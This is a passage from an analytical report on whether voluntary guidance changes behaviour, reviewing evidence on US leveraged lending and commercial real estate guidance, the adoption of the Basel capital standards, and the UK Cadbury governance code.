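The registry also shows that a Federal Reserve stress test cannot fully explain why big banks reduced their risky share, because banks outside the stress tests reduced theirs as well. These annual tests estimate whether big banks could survive a severe recession. In October 2014, two weeks before the clarifications, the Federal Reserve published a test scenario in which risky corporate loans did especially badly, and big banks might have cut back to prepare for it.

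This result fits less well with Kim and colleagues' finding that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured, since a small bank that turns down a few risky loans changes its own mix of loans considerably but hardly affects the market.

The figures for foreign banks are harder to explain. In the full sample, their risky share fell by 27 to 40 points, against 4 to 16 points at American banks, and some of the American estimates were not statistically significant. Calem and colleagues treated foreign banks as not directly subject to the guidance, so one would expect those banks to react less. They suggest that the European debt crisis had made foreign banks more cautious. Another possible reason is that US regulators do supervise foreign banks' American operations. The gap mostly disappeared among the 125 most active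 lenders, but something besides the guidance may still have contributed to the fall.

Calem and colleagues saw no clear shift among nonbanks, but this is weak evidence that risky lending did not move to them. Nonbanks already lent almost exclusively to risky borrowers, so their risky share could hardly rise, and the registry omits loans that nonbanks arranged themselves. The study is more informative about which loans banks gave up. Loans rated CCC or below, the lowest ratings, did not decline after the clarifications, so the reduction came from risky loans with higher ratings.

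### The commercial real estate guidance

The 2006 guidance on commercial real estate loans was much more precise. These loans finance offices, shops, warehouses, blocks of flats and new construction. They had caused many banks to fail in the property slump of the 1980s, and by late 2005 they were growing at more than 15 per cent a year. In January 2006, federal regulators published draft guidance with two numerical thresholds above which they would consider a bank's concentration in these loans high.

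Both thresholds are set as a percentage of a bank's capital, its own funds that absorb losses. A bank crossed the first if its commercial real estate loans exceeded 300 per cent of its capital, and the second if its construction and land loans exceeded 100 per cent. Banks above either threshold could expect closer scrutiny and perhaps a demand for more capital.

Many bankers objected that the thresholds were too low and that examiners would treat them as limits. In the final version, issued in December 2006, the regulators applied the 300 per cent test only to banks whose property lending had also grown by more than half in three years, and stated that the thresholds were not limits.

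Bassett and Marsh (2014), in *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation*, compared banks above and below the thresholds, using the quarterly reports that every American bank must file. Their main calculation covers 2,837 banks between 1991 and 2011. Leaving out the period when the guidance was still a draft, its core is:

growth = a + b₁ × above + b₂ × after + b₃ × (above × after) + controls

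Here "above" is 1 for a bank over the threshold and 0 otherwise, and "after" is 1 once the guidance is final and 0 before the draft. The coefficient b₁ measures how fast concentrated banks normally grow compared with others, and b₂ measures what changed for all banks after 2006, including the financial crisis. The effect of the guidance should appear in b₃, the additional change at concentrated banks.

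The figures below are their estimates of growth in total commercial real estate lending, in percentage points per quarter, compared with a bank below the threshold before the guidance.

| | Before the draft | After the final version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks below the threshold | 0 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| Banks above the threshold | −0.94 | −3.40 | −2.46 |

Growth slowed in both groups, but by 1.16 points more at the concentrated banks (2.46 − 1.30). The extra slowdown is substantial, since this lending grew by an average of 2.2 per cent a quarter over the whole period. Bassett and Marsh also give a larger figure, the gap in growth between the two groups after the guidance, which was more than 2 points a quarter, or 8 a year. That figure overstates the guidance's possible effect because it includes the 0.94 points by which concentrated banks already lagged.

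The banks also changed their other lending. After the final guidance, banks with heavy property lending saw growth in ordinary business loans slow by an extra 0.68 points a quarter, although the guidance did not cover those loans. Their consumer lending grew faster. Some of the risk that regulators wanted banks to shed may have moved into other parts of the same bank. Some businesses outside property may also have found it harder to borrow.

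### Whether the property market was turning anyway

The guidance came just before the worst property crash in decades. Banks with the most property loans were the most exposed to the crash and might have cut back their property lending even without a letter. Bassett and Marsh regard this as the main difficulty in their study.

The controls deal with part of this problem. They cover each bank's own bad loans, house prices and unemployment in the states where it had branches, and the losses its competitors would suffer in the following quarter. That last control stands in for trouble that bankers could foresee but that had not yet reached the accounts. However, property markets are very local, so a state average can hide a collapse in one city.

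Another approach is to compare banks just above and just below the threshold, since a bank at 310 per cent should face much the same market as a bank at 290. In 2006, lending grew noticeably more slowly just above the 300 per cent threshold than just below it. In 1999, when there was no threshold, growth had tended to rise with concentration. This comparison is most useful for the first year, because banks below the threshold soon had reason to slow their lending too, to avoid crossing it.

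The test that most weakens the case that the guidance had an effect covers the previous business cycle. Bassett and Marsh repeated their calculation with data up to 2004, pretending that regulators had issued the same draft in 1999 and finalised it in 2000. Concentrated banks again slowed more than others, by 0.78 points per quarter, even though there was no guidance. If such banks slow this much around any recession, the guidance can account for only 0.38 of the 1.16 points.

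The difference of 0.38 is also imprecise. Its standard error is about the same size, according to a rough calculation from the published figures that treats the two estimates as independent. The data are therefore compatible with no effect on total property lending after 2006, and with an effect almost three times the estimate.

Bassett and Marsh also checked banks with heavy concentrations of ordinary business loans, for which regulators had set no threshold. Growth in those loans slowed by an extra 0.64 points after 2006. This again suggests that concentrated banks were pulling back generally, although some may have read the property guidance as a warning about all concentrations.

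The evidence for a real effect is stronger for construction loans during 2006, while the guidance was still a draft. Their growth slowed by about 2.5 percentage points a quarter more at banks above the construction threshold than at other banks, and the estimate hardly changed when Bassett and Marsh controlled for every shock common to all banks. When they ran a placebo test as if the draft had been issued in 1999, the slowdown was much smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between the groups disappeared once construction lending collapsed across the country, presumably because every bank was cutting back.

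The slowdown in ordinary business lending also suggests that the guidance had an effect, since property-heavy banks had shown no such pattern in the earlier cycle. Together, the tests make some effect likely, but the headline estimate of 1.16 points is probably too high.

The regulators' own review, *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance* (Friend, Glenos and Nichols, 2013), reported that 31 per cent of commercial banks exceeded at least one of the concentration levels in 2006 and only 11 per cent did at the end of 2011. Friend and colleagues reached no firmer conclusion about what caused the fall. They did not formally test what would have happened without the guidance, and they thought it likely that many banks with high concentrations were in the hardest-hit markets.

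Much of the decline also came from banks failing or merging. Bassett and Marsh found that, of the banks above the 300 per cent line at the end of 2005, more than 35 per cent later failed or merged and 24 per cent were still above it in 2011. The other 40 per cent or so survived and moved below the line, most of them by raising capital as well as reducing their property loans.

The thresholds identified risky banks. Among banks that exceeded both, 23 per cent failed during the downturn, compared with 0.5 per cent of those that exceeded neither. Banks above the construction threshold accounted for an estimated 80 per cent of the deposit insurance fund's losses between 2007 and 2011. These figures support the regulators' choice of thresholds, but they do not show that the guidance prevented failures, because we don't know how many of the same banks would have failed without it. Bassett and Marsh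 left the question of whether banks became safer to later research.

### Specific numbers, close supervision and migration

Bank managers and examiners could both tell whether a bank was above the threshold in the property guidance, because they could work out the ratio from a report the bank already filed. This raised p, the chance in the previous section's decision rule that a regulator would notice a departure. Some banks began to adjust while the guidance was still a draft. Under the 2013 leveraged lending guidance, by contrast, two banks could make the same loan and disagree about whether the guidance applied.

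A number is not enough if the guidance's scope is unclear. The 2013 guidance gave a figure of six times earnings, and White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit* notes that bankers sometimes regarded the guidance's more specific expectations as "bright line" tests. Yet banks did not cut back until the agencies had clarified which loans and which parts of a banking group the guidance covered.

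The property thresholds seem to have had less effect in late 2015, when regulators reminded banks of the same 300 and 100 per cent figures. According to *Can't keep CRE down*, an article in the trade magazine Banking Exchange, most banks that specialised in property lending did not cut back. Property values were rising, so turning down loans meant giving up profits, whereas in 2007 many of the same kinds of loans were about to lose money anyway. Guidance may have its largest measured effect when following it costs least, which is also when researchers find it hardest to separate the effect of the guidance from that of the market.

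Putting a precise number in the guidance made it easier to follow, but also easier for examiners to enforce as if it were a rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that examiners had often treated the property thresholds as strict caps, despite the regulators' assurances, and had sometimes calculated the ratios wrongly.

The role of close supervision is less clear. In Kim and colleagues' study, the large, closely supervised banks reacted most. The heaviest property lenders, small and medium-sized banks that saw examiners much less often, seem to have reacted too. Perhaps constant contact with examiners matters most when guidance is vague, because banks then need someone to explain what the regulator means. The two cases fit this explanation, but they also differ in the type of loan, the size of the banks and the state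 of the economy.

Evidence that borrowers switched lenders comes mainly from the leveraged lending case. Bassett and Marsh tracked changes within banks and did not follow borrowers who went elsewhere. If property developers turned away by a bank above the concentration threshold borrowed from one below it, total property lending would have fallen by less than the estimate implies.

### The legal challenge and the withdrawal

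Opponents challenged the legal status of the leveraged lending guidance once it had begun to affect business. In October 2017, the GAO concluded that the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress so that it can vote on whether to reject them. The agencies had never sent Congress the guidance. The Act's definition of a rule includes many non-binding statements, so the GAO's conclusion did not mean that banks had a legal duty to comply. But it gave opponents a procedural reason to demand that the agencies start again.

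In September 2018, the agencies jointly stated that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, and the Federal Reserve's 2021 regulation bound its own staff to much the same position. The effect of these statements on leveraged lending is uncertain. S&P saw terms weakening in 2018, but its recovery estimates had been lower since the beginning of 2017, before the GAO gave its opinion.

The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the 2013 guidance and the 2014 clarifications on 5 December 2025 (OCC, 2025). They called the guidance "overly restrictive" and said it had unintentionally covered loans to financially strong companies too. They also cited the failure to submit it to Congress, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2025).

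In a statement reported by Banking Dive, the agencies also blamed the guidance for a significant drop in banks' share of leveraged lending and for "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter". Kim and colleagues' results support part of this claim, since nonbanks took over lending soon after the clarifications. But the results cannot show that the guidance caused the growth of private lending funds over the following decade. Congress and the regulators were tightening many other requirements for banks in the same period, as White & Case point out, and those may also have driven borrowers to nonbanks.

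The agencies still expect each bank to choose its own definition of a leveraged loan, apply consistent lending standards and keep this lending within the risk it has decided to accept. Examiners will continue to review the bank's lending standards, risk ratings and reserves. If the agencies want to issue more detailed guidance, they intend to put it through public notice and comment, according to Reg Report's *Agencies rescind 12-years-old guidance on leveraged lending* (2025). That process would remove much of the speed that makes guidance attractive to a regulator.

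The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal and declined to comment on it. Its version of the guidance was still in place later that month, though Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) called it an open question whether that version had any legal effect. A JPMorgan analyst expected the Federal Reserve to follow the other two agencies.

It is not yet known whether the withdrawal has brought lending back to banks. Within days of the announcement, the same analyst thought it could speed up business lending, "potentially sharply at some banks", and another, at RBC Capital Markets, predicted faster loan growth at first and higher losses in the next downturn. A later rise in banks' market share would not be enough to confirm these forecasts, because changes in interest rates or in investors' enthusiasm for private lending funds could also cause it. If banks'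 share stays flat, the guidance may still have done harm, because nonbanks have had more than a decade to build relationships with borrowers.

The split between the agencies could provide a comparison group for as long as it lasts. The OCC supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve directly supervises some state-chartered ones, so a researcher could compare the two groups' leveraged lending before and after December 2025. The largest banks would complicate this comparison because many are national banks that belong to holding companies under the Federal Reserve, and their managers may wait for both regulators to act before they change their lending.

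## Basel banking standards, studied across countries

The Basel Committee agrees on non-binding standards, which each country then writes into its own binding rules. American regulators, by contrast, send supervisory letters directly to the banks they examine.

Once a government has written the Basel standards into national law, a bank that raises more capital to meet them is obeying the law. Only the governments had a free choice, so Basel is primarily evidence about how states respond to non-binding guidance, and only secondarily about how firms do. The closest equivalent in AI would be a safety standard that governments negotiated with each other and then enacted at home.

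The four levels of effect apply to governments too. A country whose rules match a Basel text has conformed, but it has changed its conduct only if it would otherwise have written different rules. Whether risk then falls depends on what supervisors and banks do with the rules.

### From Basel I to Basel III

Basel I, which the Committee agreed in 1988, required internationally active banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighting means counting safer loans at less than their full value. A loan to a company counted in full, a typical home mortgage counted at half, and a loan to the government of most rich countries counted at zero. A bank that lent 100 in each category would need capital of 8 + 4 + 0 = 12.

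*The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) describes how the standards grew from 30 pages in Basel I to more than 600 in Basel III. Basel I did little to distinguish risky loans from safe ones of the same type, and banks exploited this. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks estimate risks with their own models if their supervisors approved. The 2008 financial crisis exposed its weaknesses, and the Committee agreed Basel III in stages from 2010. Basel III kept the minimum capital requirement at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, but raised the part that had to be Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses most reliably, from 4 to 6 per cent of those assets. It also added a capital buffer of 2.5 per cent, a minimum stock of assets that a bank can sell quickly, and extra capital requirements for the biggest banks.

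The Committee published the last parts of Basel III in December 2017 and January 2019. Its members eventually agreed to apply them from 1 January 2023.

### Which countries implemented Basel I

A few rich countries wrote Basel I. By 2005, about 120 countries reported applying it, though most had no obligation to follow it.

Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, assembled data on 107 countries and tested which economic and political characteristics predicted whether a country had implemented the Basel accord. Market forces explained part of the pattern. Ho takes this as support for the view that international law works through reputation, since a country that ignores a well-known standard may look like a riskier place to do business.

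Democracy was one of the most consistent predictors that a country would implement the accord, which fits theories that democratic governments take legal commitments more seriously. Some evidence also linked corruption and divided government to less implementation.

Ho found that governments that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to implement the capital standard. This is the most surprising result, because governments that learned from a crisis should have been keener on the standard. Ho does not treat it as a statistical fluke. One possible explanation is that a crisis leaves banks short of capital, so a government that enforced an 8 per cent minimum would have to close or rescue many of them.

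This kind of comparison can show which countries adopt a standard, but it gives much weaker evidence about why. Democracies tend to be richer and to have larger banks with more foreign business, and a statistical model can adjust only for measured differences. Countries also copy their neighbours and trading partners, so 107 countries provide less evidence than 107 independent decisions would.

The accord was also available to every country at the same time, so there is no comparison group of countries without it. Some governments would probably have set a minimum capital ratio anyway. Ho's results therefore show whether states conformed to the accord, but not how many of them changed policy because of it or whether their banks became safer.

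### Why countries adopt standards that fit them badly

The Basel Committee wrote Basel II and III mainly for large international banks in countries with sophisticated financial markets. Jones and Zeitz studied countries outside the Committee, using surveys in which regulators reported which parts they had put into rules. They divided Basel II into ten parts and Basel III into eight, and had data on 100 jurisdictions for 2015.

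| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions applying at least one part | 71 | 41 |
| Jurisdictions applying none | 29 | 59 |
| Average number of parts applied | 3.52 of 10 | 1.34 of 8 |

The last row shows that a typical country had adopted about a third of Basel II more than ten years after the agreement. The first row alone could give the mistaken impression that Basel II had become a worldwide standard.

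Regulators have several reasons to adopt the Basel standards. Writing rules from scratch is expensive, and a regulator who followed international practice is easier to defend after a crisis. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have encouraged countries to adopt international standards. Foreign banks that already comply at home may lobby for the same rules abroad, because local competitors will find them harder to meet.

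A country's own banks may want the rules too. Before a foreign bank opens a branch, the host country's supervisors check whether the bank's home regulation is adequate, which in practice means close to the Basel standards. If they think it is not, they can insist on a separately incorporated subsidiary, which costs more to run. Jones and Zeitz cite research that identifies access to foreign markets as a major reason Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I.

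These motives have little to do with whether a standard suits the country's own banks. Basel II's simpler method for credit risk, for example, relies on ratings from outside agencies. In countries where few companies are rated, the method gives nearly the same result as Basel I, so the supervisor does extra work for little gain. A shortage of trained staff helps explain why Ethiopia stayed with Basel I.

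Countries therefore tend to adopt the easier parts. Only 19 of the jurisdictions let banks use their own models for any type of risk, and that number had not grown since 2010. A low score may reflect a sensible choice. A supervisor who cannot check a bank's model is probably right to forbid it, and a country that adopted all ten parts of Basel II without the staff to run them could end up with weaker supervision.

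Jones and Zeitz also tested their explanations statistically. Countries with larger financial sectors relative to their economies adopted more of both standards, and they found some evidence that international banks and better regulation mattered. They call the tests "proofs of concept" because the sample had so few countries and the characteristics tend to occur together. The survey was voluntary, and regulators with something to report were probably more likely to answer, so the true averages may be even lower.

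Rules on paper can also fail to change what banks do. Powerful family-owned banks in Malaysia and Thailand resisted disclosure requirements that would have revealed how much they lent to connected businesses. Because formal rules and actual practice can differ, Jones and Zeitz draw no conclusions from their data about how banks behaved.

### How the measure changes the verdict on Basel III

Committee members have a stronger commitment because they have promised to implement Basel III in full. In October 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) reported good progress among its 27 member jurisdictions. The trade publication Risk.net, using the same cut-off date of 30 September, was less positive in *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. On 9 March 2026, the Committee's oversight body welcomed progress on implementation (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome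 progress to implement Basel III*, 2026).

| What counts as implementation | Share of jurisdictions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on credit risk, operational risk and the output floor in force | around 80% | Basel Committee, 2025 |
| Rules on changes in the credit risk of derivatives partners in force | nearly 70% | Basel Committee, 2025 |
| Rules on market risk in force | nearly 40% | Basel Committee, 2025 |
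| Every revised standard in force | about a third | Risk.net |
| Standards in force, or soon to be | about 75% | Oversight body, 2026 |

Credit risk is the risk that borrowers will not repay, operational risk covers failures such as fraud and computer breakdowns, and market risk is the risk of losses when prices move. The output floor limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models.

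The figures are compatible. The full set includes the market-risk rules, so the share of countries with the full set cannot exceed the share with those rules, which was below 40 per cent. The March figure is higher partly because it includes countries that had not yet finished. Risk.net also found that seven jurisdictions had not even drafted rules for at least one of the eight revised standards.

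Every count weights each jurisdiction equally, so Luxembourg affects the result as much as the United States does. Eight EU countries belong to the Committee individually, so a single EU regulation that took effect in January 2025 probably accounts for much of the progress the Committee reported that year.

### Peer reviews of national rules

A country can have rules in force that differ from the Basel text. Since 2012 the Committee has checked for such differences through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, in which officials from other member countries review a jurisdiction's rules clause by clause. They list the gaps and use data from the jurisdiction's international banks to judge whether each gap is material, meaning large enough to affect banks' capital now or later. They then give one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

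The only sanction for a poor grade is embarrassment. This has some effect, because countries have often amended their rules during a review to improve the result. But in 2014 the reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because it exempted many derivatives trades from a capital charge, and the EU kept the exemption for years afterwards. The United States received a better grade, "largely compliant".

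The reviewers do not let strict rules in one area make up for weak rules in another. They examine only the rules, so a country can get a good grade even if its banks calculate their capital badly.

A separate part of the programme tested those calculations by asking large international banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. The Committee reported in 2013 that the banks' models varied widely. A bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent could have reported anything from 8 to 12 per cent for the same loans, depending on the model it used. Such results strengthened the case for an output floor.

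### The United States and the output floor

US negotiators were the floor's main supporters. According to Risk.net's *Europe’s next chore*, they insisted in 2017 that banks modelling their own requirements should not get results too far below those from the regulators' cruder formulas. Central Banking's *US blows the floors off Basel III* notes that American law already contained a similar limit, the Collins Amendment. The agreement therefore brought other countries closer to the US rule.

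The final text set the floor at 72.5 per cent. A bank's risk-weighted assets are

max(M, 0.725 × S)

where M is the total when the bank uses its approved models and S is the total under the standard formulas.

US regulators found it harder to implement the whole Basel III package at home. In 2023 the three federal bank regulators proposed rules that would have raised the main capital requirement for the affected banks by an estimated 16 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The law firm Debevoise (2026) describes a "significant backlash" to the proposal. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version that would have raised the requirement by 9 per cent for the largest banks, but neither version became final.

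On 19 March 2026 the regulators replaced the 2023 proposal with a package that would reduce requirements. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff estimated that requirements would fall by 2.4 per cent for the largest banks, or by 4.8 per cent together with planned changes to the annual stress tests. Some of the package, including a revised surcharge on the largest banks, went beyond implementing Basel III. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to seek public comment (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

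The new proposal has no output floor. It forbids banks from using their own models for credit risk, so a floor there would have nothing to limit. Banks could still model market risk, and the standard formula would cap the requirement. The difference is clearest for an imaginary bank with only market risk, for which the standard formula gives 100.

| Result of the bank's own model | Risk-weighted assets under Basel III | Under the US proposal |
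|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72.5 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 130 | 130 | 100 |

Barr cast the only vote against the package. In his dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counted more than 20 material departures that made the proposal weaker than Basel III. He warned that dropping the floor would encourage other countries to do the same and could start a "race to the bottom".

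Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, called the departures modest. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026) argued that regulators should ask whether a rule fits the risks of American banks, and that Basel leaves room for national differences. She said she would question whether the United States should take part if the Committee demanded "blind adherence". She also noted that the largest departure, the ban on models for credit risk, makes the US rule stricter than other countries' rules.

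Barr and Bowman may both be right about the text, because they are measuring different things. Barr counted the places where the proposal is weaker. Federal Reserve staff told the board that, despite its departures, the proposal would still require more capital overall than the Basel standards. But if peer reviewers followed their usual method, they would not let the stricter credit rules offset the missing floor, and could give a poor grade to a rule that requires more capital overall.

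The same problem arises within market risk. Barr said that the changes to market risk and the stress tests would together cut the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8 per cent. Staff gave a similar figure for market risk alone, but found a moderate increase when they included derivatives and the operational risk from trading.

The public had until 18 June to comment on the proposal. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out that it gave banks no compliance deadline, and that without one their risk teams would struggle to get the resources to start preparing. This suggests that nine years after the international agreement, American banks were still waiting for a binding date before spending money on preparation.

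On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rule that month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States therefore still had no final rule almost four years after the agreed start date. Once it adopts one, the number of countries counted as having Basel III will rise, even if the rule omits the floor that American negotiators had demanded.

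### The reaction in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK kept the output floor in their rules but hesitated over market risk, where their banks compete most directly with American ones. The European Commission had already postponed its market-risk rules twice when it announced a further three-year delay in June 2026. It wanted to see how the United States and Britain would implement the same standards, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026).

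In May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission would also start work later in the year on permanent changes to its market-risk rules, to keep a level playing field with the United States. By November the output floor was under discussion. The EU's version includes temporary relief for banks, and Walker (2026) found in *Rewriting the output floor* that making this relief permanent would, by 2033, reduce requirements more than the other options. On 3 December, Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, described details of the market-risk reforms that remained open.

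In January 2025, Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, announced that it would postpone its Basel III rules by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. That July it proposed delaying the new rules on models for market risk until 2028.

This looks like the race that Barr feared, but much of it began before the proposal he opposed. American delay seems to have been enough to make others hesitate. Ho found that market forces encouraged countries to implement Basel I. The same forces can discourage implementation when a major financial centre delays, because a government that moves first puts its own banks at a disadvantage. Governments are then in much the same position as the developers in Han and colleagues' model, who would all be better off if everyone acted safely but lose business if they do so alone.

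### Whether adoption made banks safer

Capital ratios rose after both Basel I and Basel III. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999), a review of Basel I that Patricia Jackson and colleagues wrote as a working paper for the Basel Committee, reports that large banks' average ratio in the main member countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. After Basel III, the strictest measure of capital at large international banks rose from about 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to more than 13 per cent in 2023.

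It is hard to say how much of either rise Basel caused. All the main banking countries adopted the standards at about the same time, and investors were also demanding stronger banks, especially after 2008. Jackson and colleagues could not clearly separate the accord's effect from that of market pressure.

Jones and Zeitz cite estimates that Basel II, by contrast, reduced capital requirements for some of the largest banks in member countries by close to 30 per cent, because the banks' own models gave lower risk weights. A country could therefore conform fully to Basel II and end up requiring less capital than before.

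Basel II often changed little in countries outside the Basel Committee. In a 2011 World Bank survey that Jones and Zeitz report, only 15 per cent of regulators in these countries said it had significantly affected the level of bank capital, usually by raising it. Many banks there already held more than the minimum, because their own regulators demanded it or because business was volatile.

More capital seems to help banks in a crisis. In *Bank Capital* (2010), Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche studied banks in several countries and found that the shares of better-capitalised banks held up better during the financial crisis. The relationship was stronger for capital as a share of total assets than for the risk-weighted ratio at the centre of the Basel standards. One would expect this if banks had been assigning their assets risk weights that were too low.

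The dispute over the 2026 proposals is partly about whether less capital will make American banks noticeably more fragile. Federal Reserve staff estimated that the recent and proposed changes together would lower requirements by about $117 billion, a little under 6 per cent of the capital in the banking system. They expected only an "immaterial" increase in the probability of bank failures. Barr disagreed in a June speech reproduced by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). He argued that a 6 per cent cut is significant because the eight firms concerned hold around 60 per cent of the sector's assets.

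The most direct test of whether compliance is linked to safety uses a different Basel text, the Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision. First published in 1997, they set out how a country should license, inspect and discipline its banks. Assessors from the IMF and the World Bank grade countries on each principle, so researchers need not rely on regulators' accounts of themselves.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache used these grades in an IMF working paper, *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2010), which covers more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's soundness by its Z-score:

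Z = (capital ÷ assets + average return on assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return

The score is roughly how many standard deviations a bank's return would have to fall below its average to wipe out its capital. A bank with capital of 8 per cent of assets, an average return of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent scores 6. If its returns were twice as volatile, it would score 3 with the same capital.

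Neither a country's overall compliance nor its grade on particular groups of principles was robustly related to its banks' Z-scores. Z-scores calculated for whole banking systems gave no clearer result.

An earlier paper by the same two economists and Thierry Tressel, *Banking on the Principles* (2008), found that banks were sounder in countries that complied with the principles on providing accurate financial information to supervisors and the public. It used a smaller sample and mainly measured soundness by banks' financial strength ratings from the credit-rating agency Moody's. The result disappeared in the larger study, which suggests that it depended on which banks and which measure the economists chose.

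Good supervision may still make banks safer, despite the later result. Assessors can misjudge a country, and errors in their grades would hide a real relationship. Z-scores from calm years also miss risks that only a crisis reveals, and governments may tighten supervision because their banks are weak, which would make compliance look less effective than it is. Still, a study of 86 countries should have had a good chance of finding a large and consistent effect of compliance on bank safety.

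## Comply-or-explain codes, studied through company reports

Under a comply-or-explain code, a company reports every year on whether it followed the guidance. Researchers can see which provisions it declined to follow and the reason it gave, whereas bank examiners keep their findings confidential. But companies report on themselves, and some of the reports are wrong.

### How the UK code works

The UK's first code came out of a run of corporate scandals. A committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, who headed the Cadbury confectionery company, began work in 1991. During its work, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed, and it emerged that the late newspaper owner Robert Maxwell had taken £440 million from his companies' pension funds. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, many people feared a heavy-handed response, perhaps even legislation on how boards should work.

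The committee instead proposed a voluntary code in its *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992). The code's two main recommendations were that a board should have at least three outside directors, who are not company executives, and that different people should serve as chair and chief executive.

In *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* (2002), Dahya, McConnell and Travlos describe two things that gave the code "teeth". The committee warned that legislation would very likely follow if companies ignored the code. From June 1993, the London Stock Exchange also required every listed company to state whether it complied and, if not, why not.

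The arrangement is much the same today. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes the code, and another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, sets the listing rules that make disclosure compulsory. Shareholders decide whether a company's reason is good enough. If they think it is not, they can press the directors to change course or vote against them.

Investors therefore apply most of the pressure to comply, as examiners do in banking, but they have less influence over executives who own a large part of the company. In Dahya and colleagues' sample, 22 companies never followed the two main recommendations. Their chief executives owned an average of about 10 per cent of the shares before the code, compared with about 2 per cent across the whole sample.

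### Whether the first code changed boards

Dahya and colleagues followed 460 industrial companies from 1989 to 1996, replacing any that left the stock exchange with a similar one. Of these, 150 followed both recommendations throughout, 288 began following them during the period, and 22 never complied. The 150 serve as a comparison group because the code required no change from them.

| | Always complied (150) | Adopted (288) |
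|---|---|---|
| Outside directors before, share of board | 48.6% | 26.1% |
| Outside directors after, share of board | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| Chief executives forced out before | 24 | 30 |
| Chief executives forced out after | 20 | 58 |

"Before" and "after" refer to the code's publication for the first group and to each company's own year of adoption for the second.

Boards changed a lot, almost entirely at companies whose boards had not already matched the code. These companies mostly added outside directors rather than removing inside ones, and the median board grew from five members to seven. Before adopting the code, 39 per cent of these companies had the same person as chair and chief executive, and afterwards none did.

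The code did not cause all of these adoptions. Of the 288 adopters, 86 had met both recommendations by the end of December 1992, the month the committee reported. A few may have acted early because they expected the code, but others were presumably changing their boards anyway.

Adding directors is easy to observe but may achieve nothing, so Dahya and colleagues looked at whether boards dismissed failing chief executives, as they are supposed to. They counted a departure as forced if the press reported a firing. They also counted resignations, and departures from companies doing badly, if the executive was under 60 and the press reported no new job or illness.

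Forced departures nearly doubled at the adopters and fell slightly at the companies that had always complied. Per 100 companies, they went from 10.4 to 20.1 in the first group and from 16.0 to 13.3 in the second. A rough difference-in-differences is therefore:

(20.1 − 10.4) − (13.3 − 16.0) = 12.4 more forced departures per 100 companies

Dahya and colleagues wanted to know whether boards were removing the right people, so they estimated an equation much like the one Bassett and Marsh used for property lending:

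log-odds of departure = a + b₁ × performance + b₂ × adopted + b₃ × (adopted × performance) + controls

The coefficient b₁ is negative because chief executives of weak companies are more likely to leave. If the code made boards stricter about poor results, b₃ should also be negative. It was negative in all four versions of the calculation, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.07. In the worst-performing quarter of companies, forced departures among adopters rose from 16 to 31. In the best-performing quarter, there were none before or after.

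The effect seems to have come from the outside directors. When Dahya and colleagues estimated the effects of the two recommendations separately, splitting the roles of chair and chief executive made no detectable difference to which chief executives lost their jobs. The estimate for outside directors was in the expected direction but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company could therefore fully follow one of the code's two main recommendations without any visible change in how its board treated a failing chief executive.

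Dahya and colleagues found little support for the objection that a struggling company might adopt the code to calm its shareholders and sack its chief executive for the same reason. The adopters had been performing about as well as their industries, and the 58 forced departures were spread fairly evenly over the three years after adoption.

The adopters ended up with about the same share of outside directors as the companies that had always complied, but they forced out their chief executives 50% more often. This difference is harder to explain. The new outside directors may have been removing weak executives whom earlier boards had kept, or something else may have made these companies quicker to dismiss their chief executives.

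*Executive turnover in UK firms* (2003), which covers listed companies from 1990 to 1995, supports the second reading. It also finds that executives lost their jobs more quickly after the Cadbury report, but it finds no evidence that boards had become more likely to remove them for poor performance. It attributes the change to the market for managers and concludes that the code's reforms did not make entrenched executives easier to remove.

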